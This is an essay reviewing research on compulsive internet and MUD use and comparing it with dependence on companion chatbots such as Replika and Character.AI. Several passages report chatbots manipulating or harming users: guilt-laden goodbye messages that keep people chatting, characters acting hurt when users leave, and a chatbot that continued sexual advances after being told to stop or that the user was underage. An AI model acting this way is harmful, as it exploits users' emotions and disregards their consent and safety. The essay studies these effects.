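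Initial results with chatbots could overstate or understate their longer-term effects. Novelty might exaggerate the first results. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over three weeks. They liked it less and told it less as time went on. But Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 new Replika users for 12 weeks and found that relationships formed gradually, so a three-week trial might end before users become attached enough for the chatbot to displace a friend.

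The change in HomeNet's results is also a poor guide to how companion chatbots will affect users over time. If Kraut was right, early users were better off by 1998 because their friends and relatives had come online, and companion chatbots have no equivalent. Companies could still improve or worsen users' experience by changing the models, so results for the version of ChatGPT that Fang and colleagues tested may not hold for later versions.

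Neither the Replika trial nor the ChatGPT trial measured loneliness after the daily sessions ended. Only a follow-up with the same families after three years revealed that HomeNet's first result had faded.

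## How heavy use ended

Some heavy users of chat rooms and MUDs lost interest, some made themselves stop, and others carried on for years. John Grohol, the psychologist who argued that socialising is not a disorder, thought heavy use was a phase.

According to a summary in IEEE-USA InSight, Grohol proposed three stages of internet use. Newcomers begin in enchantment, when the internet can become an obsession. In the second stage, disillusionment, they start to avoid some of what had attracted them. In the final stage, balance, they spend a normal amount of time online.

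Turkle's student Robert fits Grohol's stages well, since he went from more than 80 hours a week on MUDs to almost none within a school year. Eighteen of Bruckman's 57 respondents had also cut their hours, and HomeNet's effects on loneliness faded within three years. But Grohol's stages don't include a time by which users should reach balance. The same summary mentions a suggestion that some excessive users take several years to tire of chat rooms. A man who still visits every night after three years could therefore be a counterexample, or he could just be taking longer to reach balance. Testing the hypothesis would require a prediction of how many people reach balance and how soon.

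### A year later

In November 2002 and again a year later, 229 heavy users answered Meerkerk's survey. He had required participants to have at least a year of internet access at home, to exclude people going through "beginner's fascination".

Meerkerk scored compulsive use from 0 to 56 and counted anyone who scored 28 or more as compulsive. Someone who answered "sometimes" to all 14 questions, such as how often they found it difficult to stop when online, would score 28.

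| | People | Average score in 2002 | Average score a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive both times | 8 | 36.3 | 35.5 |
| Compulsive only in 2002 | 6 | 30.7 | 16.4 |
| Compulsive only a year later | 3 | 23.7 | 29.4 |
| Not compulsive either time | 212 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

Eight of the 14 people who were compulsive in 2002 (57%) were compulsive a year later, and their scores had hardly changed. Because the group was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Two surveys also can't show whether someone remained compulsive all year or recovered and relapsed in between.

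The six who improved had started closer to the cut-off, so some may have dropped below it partly because they first answered in a bad week. But their average score fell by 14 points, which is too much to be mostly chance. They still scored higher than people who had never been compulsive. The figures don't show whether they got bored, got help or got busier.

Only three of the other 215 people became compulsive during the year, and they had started with about twice the average score of those who didn't. Among experienced users, then, compulsive use looks more like a lasting problem for a few than a phase that many people pass through.

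This doesn't refute Grohol, because anyone whose enchantment lasted six months would have got over it before the survey began and been counted among the 212. The 14 would be the people who had not got over it by then. But it does suggest that people who are still compulsive after their first year can't rely on the problem passing with time, since roughly half of them will still have it a year later.

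### Four years at school

Teenagers' compulsive use did not generally fade either. *The Development of Compulsive Internet Use and Mental Health* (Ciarrochi, Parker and colleagues, 2015) followed about 2,000 pupils at 17 Catholic schools in eastern Australia from Grade 8, when they were about 14, to Grade 11. Each year the pupils answered ten of Meerkerk's 14 questions and a mental health questionnaire that covered topics such as unhappiness and losing sleep over worry.

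Average compulsive use rose over the four years among both boys and girls. Sleep loss from internet use increased faster than the other signs, while complaints from family and friends increased more slowly. Perhaps the older pupils were online after their parents had gone to bed.

Some pupils may still have recovered. Ciarrochi and colleagues analysed scores without classifying pupils as compulsive or non-compulsive, so they give no percentage to compare with Meerkerk's 57%. Pupils who started with high scores tended to have smaller increases than the others, which would be expected if some had first answered during an unusually bad period.

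An earlier study by Huang, which Ciarrochi and colleagues cite, gives a better idea of how long the problem lasts. People's scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.75 over six months and at 0.51 over two and a half years. At a correlation of 0.51, people who began two standard deviations above average would typically have improved considerably after two and a half years, but would still be about one standard deviation above average.

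In Hong Kong, by contrast, Shek, Zhu and Dou (2019) found in *Influence of Family Processes on Internet Addiction Among Late Adolescents* that internet addiction fell slightly among 3,074 pupils over their senior high school years. Neither trend is a good test of Grohol's stages, because both studies tracked pupils by school year rather than by how long they had been online. A 16-year-old with a new phone and a later bedtime might use the internet more compulsively than she did at 14, even if she had tired of everything she used to do online.

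The Australian study gives better evidence on whether compulsive use or poor mental health came first. Among pupils with equally good mental health one year, those with higher compulsive use tended to have worse mental health the next. Poor mental health did not predict later compulsive use.

The effect was small, with coefficients of 0.09 for boys and 0.08 for girls. If a typical girl scored one standard deviation higher on compulsive use, she would move from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health a year later.

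This result counts against Bruckman's view that the troubles come first, and against Caplan's model, but it isn't conclusive. Other studies that Ciarrochi and colleagues review found the opposite order, or effects in both directions. In one, social withdrawal, anxiety and depression in childhood predicted internet addiction in adolescence. The Australian pupils' troubles might likewise have begun before the study started in Grade 8. Ciarrochi and colleagues also acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have caused both problems.

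If compulsive use does harm mental health, waiting for it to fade lets the harm continue. The effect was about the same size each year, so a pupil who kept using compulsively from Grade 8 to Grade 11 might have had three years of slight extra harm.

### How newness misleads

Surveys that include many beginners can make overuse look more permanent than it is. Most of Young's Dependents, for example, had been online for less than a year, and many might have been using the internet far less by the following summer.

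Surveys of current users can also miss recovery because people who recover often leave. Suppose 100 students join a chat room in September, and 30 of them are soon staying up late there every night. By the next September, 20 of those 30 have left, along with 50 of the lighter users. A researcher who surveyed the chat room in the first month and again a year later would find that the share of users up late every night had gone from 30% to 33% (10 of the remaining 30). She might conclude that the habit never fades, although two thirds of the students who had it have stopped.

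Following the original 100 students would avoid this mistake but could introduce the opposite one. If five of the ten who still stay up late have failed their courses and left the university, a second survey sent to campus addresses would miss them. It would include only five late-night users among 95 students, about half the true rate.

Meerkerk lost 218 of his 447 participants before the second survey. Those who left had started with compulsive use scores similar to those of the people who stayed, but starting scores don't show what happened to them during the year. In the Australian study, pupils who missed at least one survey had started with higher compulsive use and worse mental health, but the differences were very small, so they probably didn't change the overall result much.

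### Stopping on purpose

Many people tried to stop before their interest faded. Some of Young's Dependents threw out their modems, which at least meant they had to go to a shop and buy another to get back online. This probably worked best for people whose resolve failed for an evening at a time.

Others tried to limit their hours or asked for support. Times Higher Education quoted a man under the name Dave who said he had tried to cut down, got angry when people told him he spent too much time online, sometimes felt guilty about it, and sometimes logged on in the morning "to steady my nerves". He then suggested a support group. Dave may have been joking, as Goldberg was. His complaints match, in order, the four questions of CAGE, a standard screening test for alcohol problems, and he had posted them to an academic discussion group on addiction, where many readers would have known the test.

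The confessions on alt.irc.recovery don't show how many members recovered or whether the group helped. Meerkerk thought online counselling might work even for people who are online too much, because they lose control of particular activities and not of the internet as a whole. For example, a man who can't leave a chat room may have no trouble closing his e-mail.

Some people looked for professional help. In an earlier study by Meerkerk's group, about a quarter of Dutch addiction and mental health workers had met someone who wanted help with an internet problem, though this doesn't show that treatment worked.

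The evidence on parents' efforts is somewhat better, because van den Eijnden and colleagues followed the smaller of their two Dutch groups for six months. Their results favour good conversations about the internet over strict rules about time online. For example, a father might ask his daughter whom she talks to and agree with her on when to stop, instead of cutting her off at nine.

However, the results don't strongly favour conversation. Ciarrochi and colleagues put the links between parenting and later compulsive use in the Dutch study at 0.02 to 0.10, while the correlation between compulsive use at the start and six months later was 0.64. Children who were struggling in the first survey were likely to be struggling in the next, whatever their parents did.

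It is also unclear whether the conversations themselves helped. Families that can discuss the internet calmly probably get on well in other ways, and *The association between parent-child relationship and problematic internet use*, a meta-analysis, describes a good relationship with parents as protective in general. Even studies that follow families over time can't rule out that strict rules are a response to the problem. A father might impose a nine o'clock limit because he sees things getting worse.

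The Hong Kong study complicates the case against strictness. Pupils whose fathers supervised them more closely started with lower levels of internet addiction, but their levels then fell more slowly. They had less room to improve, so the slower fall is weak evidence that strictness did harm. The study measured supervision in general rather than rules about time online, so it doesn't directly contradict the Dutch result.

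### Getting used to a new chatbot

If Grohol's stages applied to companion chatbots, people would start out fascinated, tire of the chatbot and then use it moderately. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, observed something like the first half of this pattern. They recruited 110 people who already used Replika or Character.AI and asked them to talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot built on one of OpenAI's models. It had no avatar or special personality, but from the second week it had access to each person's earlier conversations.

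After every session, participants rated the new chatbot on the same questions they had answered about their own companion. The table shows how many points lower the new chatbot scored than their own, on a seven-point scale.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement in the conversation | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Thinking about it a great deal | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
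| Wanting to use it more and more | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Feeling troubled without it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Participants seem to have treated the new chatbot much like their own at first, then found it disappointing in the second week. By the fourth week, the gaps in attachment and engagement were no longer statistically significant. This looks like Grohol's stages of enchantment and disillusionment, but followed by renewed attachment instead of balance.

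Four conversations are too few to support strong conclusions. Hwang and colleagues paid participants $6.50 a week to come back, so the study can't show whether people would have returned to a disappointing chatbot without payment. Twenty-six of the 110 participants had dropped out by the last week. If they were the ones who liked the chatbot least, their absence would have made the recovery look larger.

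Hwang and colleagues also estimated that most of the converging ratings would match those for people's own companions after two to four more sessions. They got this estimate by fitting a curve to the ratings and extending it. This type of curve must keep rising once it has turned upward, so it would predict growing attachment even if people were about to get bored.

All the participants had used companion chatbots before, so the study missed people who had tried one and given up, just as Meerkerk's study missed beginners. Attachment also differs from dependence, and Hwang and colleagues did not record how many hours people spent with their own companions or whether anyone had tried to stop. The study shows that people can warm to a chatbot again after an early disappointment, but not whether heavy use fades.

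### Teenagers who left Character.AI

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* comes closer to addressing how people stop. The researchers read 318 posts from January 2023 to April 2025 in which teenagers described relying on Character.AI too much.

| What the teenagers described | Posts |
|---|---|
| Realising that their use was harming them | 40 |
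| Asking for advice on how to quit | 36 |
| Using it less after new friendships, a relationship or other new priorities | 18 |
| Leaving because the chatbots had become too censored | 17 |
| Quitting and then going back | 15 |
| Trying similar sites after changes to Character.AI | 6 |
| Still thinking about it after quitting | 5 |

Some of the teenagers stopped without deciding to, as other parts of their lives took up more time. One lost the urge to use the app after spending more time with friends, and another saw no reason to role-play with a chatbot after getting a boyfriend. Bruckman's players had likewise cut their hours because of other demands, and Robert gave up MUDs once he had a job and a band. This may be the most reassuring similarity between the old and new accounts, though it is less reassuring for someone with no friends to go back to.

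Other teenagers wanted to stop and couldn't. Some repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app, one of them whenever they felt low. Young's Dependents had to buy a new modem to relapse, but reinstalling an app takes a minute and is usually free.

These numbers can't be used to calculate a recovery rate. Of the 291 posters, 268 posted only once, so a teenager who announced that she had quit might have been back a week later. Someone who gradually lost interest would have had little reason to say so on a Character.AI forum. The Reddit entries in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* have the same limitation. In those entries too, cutting down or quitting helped some people and not others.

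### Age limits and break reminders

In November 2025, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18. The teenagers' posts end seven months earlier, so they can't show its effects, but they give some idea of what to expect. When the company tightened its filters or removed characters, some teenagers got annoyed and left. Others grieved for characters they had lost, and a few looked for a replacement elsewhere.

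A ban on under-18s would probably end heavy use of Character.AI for many teenagers, but some could move to a general-purpose assistant or give a false age and remain dependent on chatbots. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 when the restriction began with users who had just turned 18. The two groups should be very similar, so a later difference in sleep, loneliness or total chatbot use would be good evidence of the restriction's effect. Hours spent on Character.AI alone would be a poor measure, because they would fall under almost any ban, even if teenagers switched to other chatbots.

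California passed a milder measure, SB 243, in 2025. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A teenager who talks for two and a half hours every night might never see the reminder.

Reminders should help most when someone has lost track of time. LaRose and his colleagues also described people who know how late it is and stay online anyway, and they would learn nothing new from a reminder. No trial seems to have tested whether break reminders help companion chatbot users stop. Companies could easily run one by varying how often reminders appear and recording session length and how soon people come back. The time until they return matters because a reminder would achieve very little if users took a ten-minute break and then talked until two in the morning.

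Companies and lawmakers generally prefer the measures with weaker evidence. Studies that followed families over time found that parents' conversations and rules had small effects. Personal accounts suggest that quitting, support groups and filters help some people. The case for the age restriction and the reminders still rests on what seems likely to work.

### Whether chatbot use will fade

Most people who try a companion chatbot will probably lose interest, as most of the Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up did. That assumption is much less safe for someone who has been struggling for a year, because more than half of the compulsive users in Meerkerk's study were still compulsive a year later.

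Updates could make heavy chatbot use less likely to fade. LambdaMOO offered much the same typed conversation year after year, whereas a chatbot company can release a better model or add a voice just as users are getting bored, and each release might start the enchantment again. The teenagers' posts show that updates can also drive people away, but a company that loses users after a change has a good reason to reverse it. It is therefore risky to count on users becoming disillusioned.

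The effect of memory is harder to predict. A chatbot that asks how yesterday's exam went may stay interesting for longer than one that has to be reminded of it. Leaving it also means giving up a shared history, and some of the teenagers mourned lost characters for this reason. Yet within four conversations, Hwang and colleagues' participants became nearly as attached to a new chatbot as to their own companion, so a long history may not be what keeps people attached. They still expected to miss their own companion more, by about two thirds of a point.

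A company could test whether a chatbot's memory affects how long heavy use lasts by giving a randomly chosen half of its new users a version that forgets each conversation when it ends. After a year, researchers could count how many people in each group were still using it heavily, and how many of those had tried to stop. They would also need to ask the people who had left whether they had lost interest or moved to another chatbot.

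## What changes when the other party is not a person

The most serious objection to applying early findings about dependence to chatbot users is that MUD players may have stayed connected because they cared about the people there. DePlane flew across the country to see a girlfriend he had met on a MUD, and Turkle's physics student had found his only romance on one. A chatbot user has no person to meet. The objection would be weak if players seldom formed lasting ties, or if people became just as attached to a program.

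### Friends and partners from a MUD

Players often formed lasting ties. Keuneke (2007), in *(Dis-)integrative Effects of MUD-Usage as Seen by the Players*, studied Avalon, a German adventure MUD with perhaps 100 to 150 regular players. She first played it for about nine months without revealing that she was a researcher, then posted a questionnaire that 50 players answered. Of these, 47 had met other players in person, 31 had made friends they saw privately, and 22 had found a steady partner through the game.

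She advertised the questionnaire on Avalon's notice board and in conversation, so sociable players were probably more likely to answer. But the 50 respondents were a large part of a small community. Even if Avalon had 150 regular players and none of the other 100 had ever met another player in person, 31% of regular players would have done so, and about 15% would have found a partner. The survey also missed people who had tried Avalon and left, who probably made fewer friends there.

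Keuneke also collected results from earlier surveys of MUD players by Utz, by Schildmann and colleagues, and by Parks and Roberts. The surveys defined friendship differently or not at all, so the exact percentages are not comparable.

| Survey | Players | Ties that moved offline |
|---|---|---|
| Utz (1995) | About 103 MUD players | About 70% had made offline friends among other players |
| Schildmann and colleagues (1995) | 62 MUD players | 87% had met online friends in person |
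| Parks and Roberts | MOO players | 38% had met online friends in person |
| Keuneke | 50 Avalon players | 94% had met other players; 62% had made friends |

In *Making friends in cyberspace*, Parks and Floyd (1996) surveyed 176 newsgroup users and found that about 60% had formed a personal relationship with someone they first met in a newsgroup. By comparison, 14% of a national random sample of 601 internet users had made friends online.

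McKenna, Green and Gleason (2002) surveyed newsgroup users twice, and according to Keuneke, 71% of the romantic relationships that had begun online still existed after two years. People whose relationships had ended may have been less willing to answer again, but the figure is far too high to support the idea that online romances were mostly fantasies.

The objection is therefore right that MUD players could gain friends. Two students might each spend 30 hours a week chatting, one on a MUD and the other with a chatbot, and each fail a course because of it. After a year, the MUD player may have three friends to visit in the summer, while the chatbot user has nobody to visit. The same amount of use could leave the chatbot user worse off.

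But this doesn't show that the first student found it harder to log off. People can also become attached without a person at the other end. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users who knew their companion was artificial still described guilt, obligation and grief, though the posts can't show how common such feelings are.

### What other people did for heavy users

Nearly half of the Avalon players (23 of 50) had neglected offline friends, at least for a while, because they preferred to play. Keuneke interviewed 20 players, choosing people who had reported neglect where she could, and 11 of them had been through a period of neglecting friends. It typically lasted between six months and a year, and seven of the 11 had come out of it by the time of the interview.

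Their friends were the main reason. Enno, 18, noticed that nobody invited him out at weekends any more because they assumed he would be playing, and decided to put his offline life first. Clara's friends gave her "quite a kick up my backside". Dirk got a talking-to from his former girlfriend, a good friend and the person who had introduced him to Avalon.

Most of this help came from outside the game, so a chatbot user with good friends could get it too. However, most of the interviewed players had been introduced to Avalon by friends, who knew the game and could tell when someone was playing too much. A woman who talks to a chatbot in bed was probably not introduced to it by a friend who will notice that she is still talking to it at three in the morning. Her friends may see that she is tired and turns down invitations, but not know why.

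People inside a MUD could also lead a player to other people. Julia, who was 35, started playing after her marriage ended and she lost most of her social circle, mainly her husband's friends. She estimated that she had since met more than 100 Avalon players in person, grown closer to about 30, and made no more than five real friends. She still didn't go out much, but she travelled more and found it easier to get to know people when she did go out.

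Julia could have talked to a chatbot about her divorce, and it could have encouraged her to go out, but it couldn't have brought her to a party with 30 people she already half knew. She also confided in other players only after meeting them in person, and then preferred to do it by typing. For her, the game and the meetings supported each other, so her experience is poor evidence that typed conversation alone helps lonely people.

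Human partners also had needs. A player who wanted to talk about a bad day might have to hear about someone else's first, or find that his friend was tired of the subject. This could be frustrating, but it is also how people learn to get along. In the posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user valued a chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner that never asked for anything in return. Another thought that getting most of what they wanted from a chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet their expectations.

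Such a change in expectations is plausible, but one person's impression is weak evidence for it. Someone who already finds people disappointing may be more drawn to chatbots. The trial by Chandra and colleagues suggested the opposite, though it involved only light use.

### Mostly in pairs

Diane Schiano, a psychologist at Interval Research, found that LambdaMOO's players spent much more time in private, one-to-one conversation than in large gatherings, even though 100 people might be connected at once. In this respect, using LambdaMOO was more like talking alone with a chatbot than the number of connected players suggests.

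Schiano (1997), in *The First Noble Truth of CyberSpace*, objected that dramatic claims about MUDs, including widespread addiction, tended to come from researchers' own experience as players and interviews with a few others. Her team also used surveys and interviews, but added logs of every character's location, recorded about once a minute over two-week periods. These logs include the quiet evenings with the same friend that a player may forget when recalling a more memorable party.

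The logs are limited evidence, since they could show two characters in the same room while one player was away making dinner. A typical player's habits may also differ from those of someone who is online for 80 hours a week. Schiano's results seemed to count against widespread addiction, but a small number of people in serious trouble would barely affect the overall pattern.

Using a companion chatbot is much more like talking privately with one familiar partner than like attending a party. The lack of a crowd is therefore a weaker reason to reject the old findings than it first appears. The crowd still mattered, because a player whose friend stopped answering could find somebody else on the list of connected players, and could also introduce the two friends to each other. A chatbot user can start a conversation with a second character, but she will not meet other people through it.

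### Agreement on demand

Chatbots are often more agreeable than people, which may make them harder to give up. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a University of British Columbia article about the "AI Genie" study, lists agreeableness among the factors that contributed to addiction. A chatbot that keeps endorsing the user's feelings and opinions could become more attractive than a friend who sometimes disagrees.

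The people who posted may be right that agreeable replies made it hard for them to stop. But nearly all users of these chatbots get similarly agreeable replies, and most don't report being unable to stop, so agreeableness alone can't explain who becomes dependent. It could still raise the risk for everyone, or matter mainly to people who get little approval elsewhere. A company could test this by randomly giving some users a version that disagrees more often and measuring how easily each group cuts down.

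Some people also keep returning to a chatbot that criticizes them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI donated for research. One woman talked to a character called Gackt about her boyfriend. Gackt kept attributing the trouble to her emotional patterns and urging her to change. She protested that she felt blamed, but kept confiding in it and asking for advice.

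This woman's case shows that a chatbot doesn't have to flatter someone to keep her talking, though one case can't show that agreement is unimportant. After a disagreement, a friend might refuse to discuss the boyfriend any further or stop calling for a week, but Gackt would always discuss him again.

### A character made to order

MUD players could invent their own personas but not those of other players. They still idealised each other, as Walther's hyperpersonal model would predict, but the other player was likely to do something eventually that didn't fit the ideal. Meeting in person was a harder test.

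Ulrike, a 20-year-old, played a girlish character called "little elf" in Avalon. Some of the men she met declared within a week that they couldn't live without her. She had hopes of her own, and was disappointed when she met players in person. She eventually decided that feelings formed inside the game were illusions and that she couldn't trust anyone she hadn't met.

A companion chatbot has no person behind it who might turn out to differ from the description. A user's idea of the character she designed may therefore last longer than Ulrike's idea of the men in Avalon, though no study seems to have compared the two.

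But companion chatbots often fail to produce the character the user asked for. In posts analysed by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user had set up a parent figure that the chatbot kept turning into a sexual partner. Another had created a female character who was attracted only to women, but a male character pursued her anyway. Several users repeatedly reminded a companion of things it had forgotten. These failures could disillusion users, as a disappointing meeting did. They could also take up a lot of time, since a user who believes one more correction will fix the character has a reason to stay.

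### Being asked to stay

Friends on a MUD sometimes encouraged each other to stay too long. DePlane had asked the crowd to dare him to reach 48 hours. But a friend who begged for another ten minutes usually had a class in the morning too. The friend was also a real person who might be hurt if the other player vanished, and those feelings deserved some weight.

A chatbot can make the same plea, though it has no class and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings to hurt. One user in the posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied described a character that acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. A woman in the donated conversations told her companion, Alaric, that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. Alaric had just expressed support and admiration, so her guilt didn't depend on a complaint.

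Laestadius and colleagues described the same problem in *Too human and not human enough*, an earlier analysis of Reddit posts about Replika. Some users came to feel that Replika had needs and that they were responsible for meeting them. People feel similar guilt toward human friends, but guilt toward a chatbot can make a user lose sleep or miss a date without benefiting anybody.

Companies sometimes show users messages that make it harder to leave. According to UBC, users who tried to delete a Character.AI account saw a warning that they would lose "the love we shared" and their memories together. The company wrote this as though it, or the chatbot, had been the user's lover. Someone who had spent weeks deciding to quit would see the warning just as she tried to do so.

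The best test of such messages is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. They found that when users said goodbye, popular companion apps often used guilt or hinted that the user would miss something. In controlled experiments, these kinds of responses kept people chatting after they had tried to leave. Curiosity and annoyance seemed to explain the extra time better than enjoyment did.

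This is stronger evidence than the posts, because the researchers controlled which farewell each person received. It shows that wording can prolong a conversation, but not that anyone became dependent, since a person might answer one irritating message and then delete the app. A longer trial could compare ordinary goodbyes with guilt-inducing ones over several months and record how many people kept to their own limits.

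### A company that writes the replies

AOL also profited from long conversations while it charged by the hour, so a commercial interest in heavy use is not new. But AOL did not write its subscribers' messages, so it could do very little to keep two friends chatting once they got bored.

A companion chatbot company controls the replies as well as the price. It could record which replies bring people back and adjust the model to produce more of them, so the comparison with AOL understates the risk in one respect. With a flat monthly fee, the company earns nothing directly from an extra hour of use, but users who grow attached may be more likely to renew.

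Some users have described this. One kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and another was thinking of spending money they didn't really have to see how a new companion would develop. Namvarpour and colleagues found that 15% of the posts they analysed mentioned subscriptions, updates, technical failures or other aspects of the platform in connection with these relationships. This category is too broad to show how many users overspend.

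Dongwook Yoon, senior author on the AI Genie study, told UBC that companies' deliberate design decisions were contributing to addiction. Users' posts can show that a feature kept someone online, but not why the company built it. A memory feature, for example, makes a companion harder to replace and saves users from repeating themselves. To learn which purpose mattered, researchers would need to see the company's plans and tests and find out whether it kept the feature after learning that it made stopping harder.

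### When the character changes

In February 2023 the company behind Replika stopped the chatbot from taking part in erotic role-play. Many users felt that a partner had turned cold overnight, and the company restored the feature for existing customers the following month. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Some users had become attached to the older model's personality, and after they protested, OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers.

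Human friends change too, but a company can alter thousands of companions in an afternoon. One user in the posts described an update as an unwanted breakup, and another said the character was dead to them. The characters kept their names and chat histories but lost their familiar way of writing, which for one person included the character's emojis and excited punctuation.

Even an outage can upset users. Namvarpour and colleagues describe someone who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Others copied old conversations into new accounts, and one built a replacement service because they couldn't stand waiting for access. These reports are good evidence that losing a companion distresses some people, but weaker evidence that the distress lasts, particularly since Hwang and colleagues' participants soon grew attached to a new chatbot.

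MUDs had a partial parallel, because the wizards who ran them could remove a player's character. In 1993 a LambdaMOO wizard removed Mr. Bungle, whose player had used a program to make other people's characters appear to perform violent sexual acts. The player soon returned under another name.

The person who played a character was still there after the character was erased. Ulrike deleted her character when the men in Avalon frightened her, and returned soon afterwards with a new one. If a wizard had deleted it instead, her friends could still have telephoned her, or she could have come back and told them who she was.

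Felix, the Amherst player, was upset when his college banned MUDs altogether, a loss closer to what happens when a chatbot company shuts down its service. He might still have reached his friends by e-mail, but a Replika user has no such alternative. One person in the posts thought they could recreate a character on another service, but that it wouldn't be the same companion. Findings about players losing a MUD therefore probably understate how completely a chatbot user can lose a relationship, though most users may care much less about theirs than Felix did about his friends.

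### Whether a chatbot is safer than a stranger

The absence of a person can also protect users. MUD players had to trust what strangers said about who they were and what they wanted. A chatbot has no desires of its own to hide, it can't follow someone home, and it has no jealous former boyfriend.

Ulrike's story shows how harmful relationships formed on a MUD could be. She started playing Avalon in earnest after leaving home for her first job, and soon spent every evening on it until she went to bed. She visited a player she had met there, who pressured her, and she slept with him because she was afraid he would harm her. For three or four months she cried at the computer every day. She could talk about it only with people on the MUD, which tied her to it even more closely.

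A companion chatbot could not have done that to her. It might have absorbed just as many of her evenings, but she would have been physically safe. It also couldn't have given her what eventually helped: several friends and a partner from the same MUD. She insisted that she had fallen in love with him at a players' gathering, not in the game.

Chatbot users are safe from strangers, but the chatbot can still harass them. One user told a chatbot to stop an unwanted advance, and it replied that it would continue. Another said they were underage, but the sexual role-play went on. Namvarpour and colleagues classified 801 posts (20%) as being about chatbots pushing conversations towards romantic, sexual or gendered roles. These users were in less danger than Ulrike was in a stranger's home, because they could close the app or edit the chatbot's message. But a teenager who has asked a chatbot to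 stop should not have to edit its reply herself.

Namvarpour and colleagues worry that such conversations could teach teenagers that a refusal is negotiable. This is plausible, especially for someone with no other experience of romance, but the researchers did not measure anyone's attitudes to consent before and after the conversations. The unwanted sexual messages are harmful in themselves, but their effect on later relationships is still unknown.

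Low-risk practice can also be useful. One user rehearsed romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. In Keuneke's survey, 13 of the 50 players thought Avalon had made them better at making friends offline. In both cases, people seem to have practised where embarrassment mattered less. But Avalon's players practised on people who could dislike them, so they also learned what people disliked. A chatbot that welcomes every approach might build a user's confidence without improving their judgment.

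### Reliance and harm in donated conversations

Most evidence on these features comes from people who already think something has gone wrong. The donated conversations are useful because donors did not have to describe themselves as addicted. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations from 110 adults, after excluding those that were only role-play because a character's despair might not be the user's.

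The study used separate lists for reliance and harm. The first covered 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, such as seeking comfort from the chatbot or leaving emotional judgments to it. The second covered 35 kinds of harm, including distress, lost confidence and damage to other relationships. Several researchers read each conversation and kept a label only if a majority agreed.

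The researchers found at least one of the reliance behaviours in 72 conversations (63.2%), but found harm in only 12 (10.5%). Most people who showed some sign of reliance did so only occasionally. The behaviours appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, and five conversations accounted for about 61% of those messages.

The most common behaviour, found in 58 of the 72 conversations, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, as when a user asked a character to describe its life as a spy. Companion chatbots are meant to be used this way, so the 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance. Behaviours closer to dependence were much rarer. Five conversations contained a statement that the user had no need to talk to others, and one showed the user returning compulsively.

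Compulsive return would have been hard to detect, though. Of the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half donated histories covering less than about two and a half hours. A researcher can't tell from one evening's conversation whether the user comes back every night. The records would also omit a failed exam or an argument with a husband unless the user mentioned it, so the true rate of harm could be higher than 10.5%.

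It could also be lower, depending on what counts as harm. Nguyen and colleagues counted dependency and attachment as harms, although both are very close to the behaviours they counted as reliance. When emotional dependence appeared together with a harm, that harm was most often dependency. This part of the relationship between reliance and harm is nearly automatic and shouldn't be taken as evidence that reliance leads to something worse.

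Negative emotions were the largest group of harms, and some were easy to attribute to the chatbot. One man told Replika that his wife of 20 years had been unfaithful, and it responded by asking his name. He was understandably furious, though his anger may not have lasted. The reply did him real harm, but much less than the infidelity did.

Another woman's case is harder to judge. She had been telling a chatbot called Lexa about her family, and it encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one, that she didn't want to go on living as she was, and that she was beginning to hate herself. The researchers gave this as an example of negative emotion alongside private disclosure. The advice was good, and a friend might well have given it, but a friend could also have come over that evening or helped her look for a therapist she could afford.
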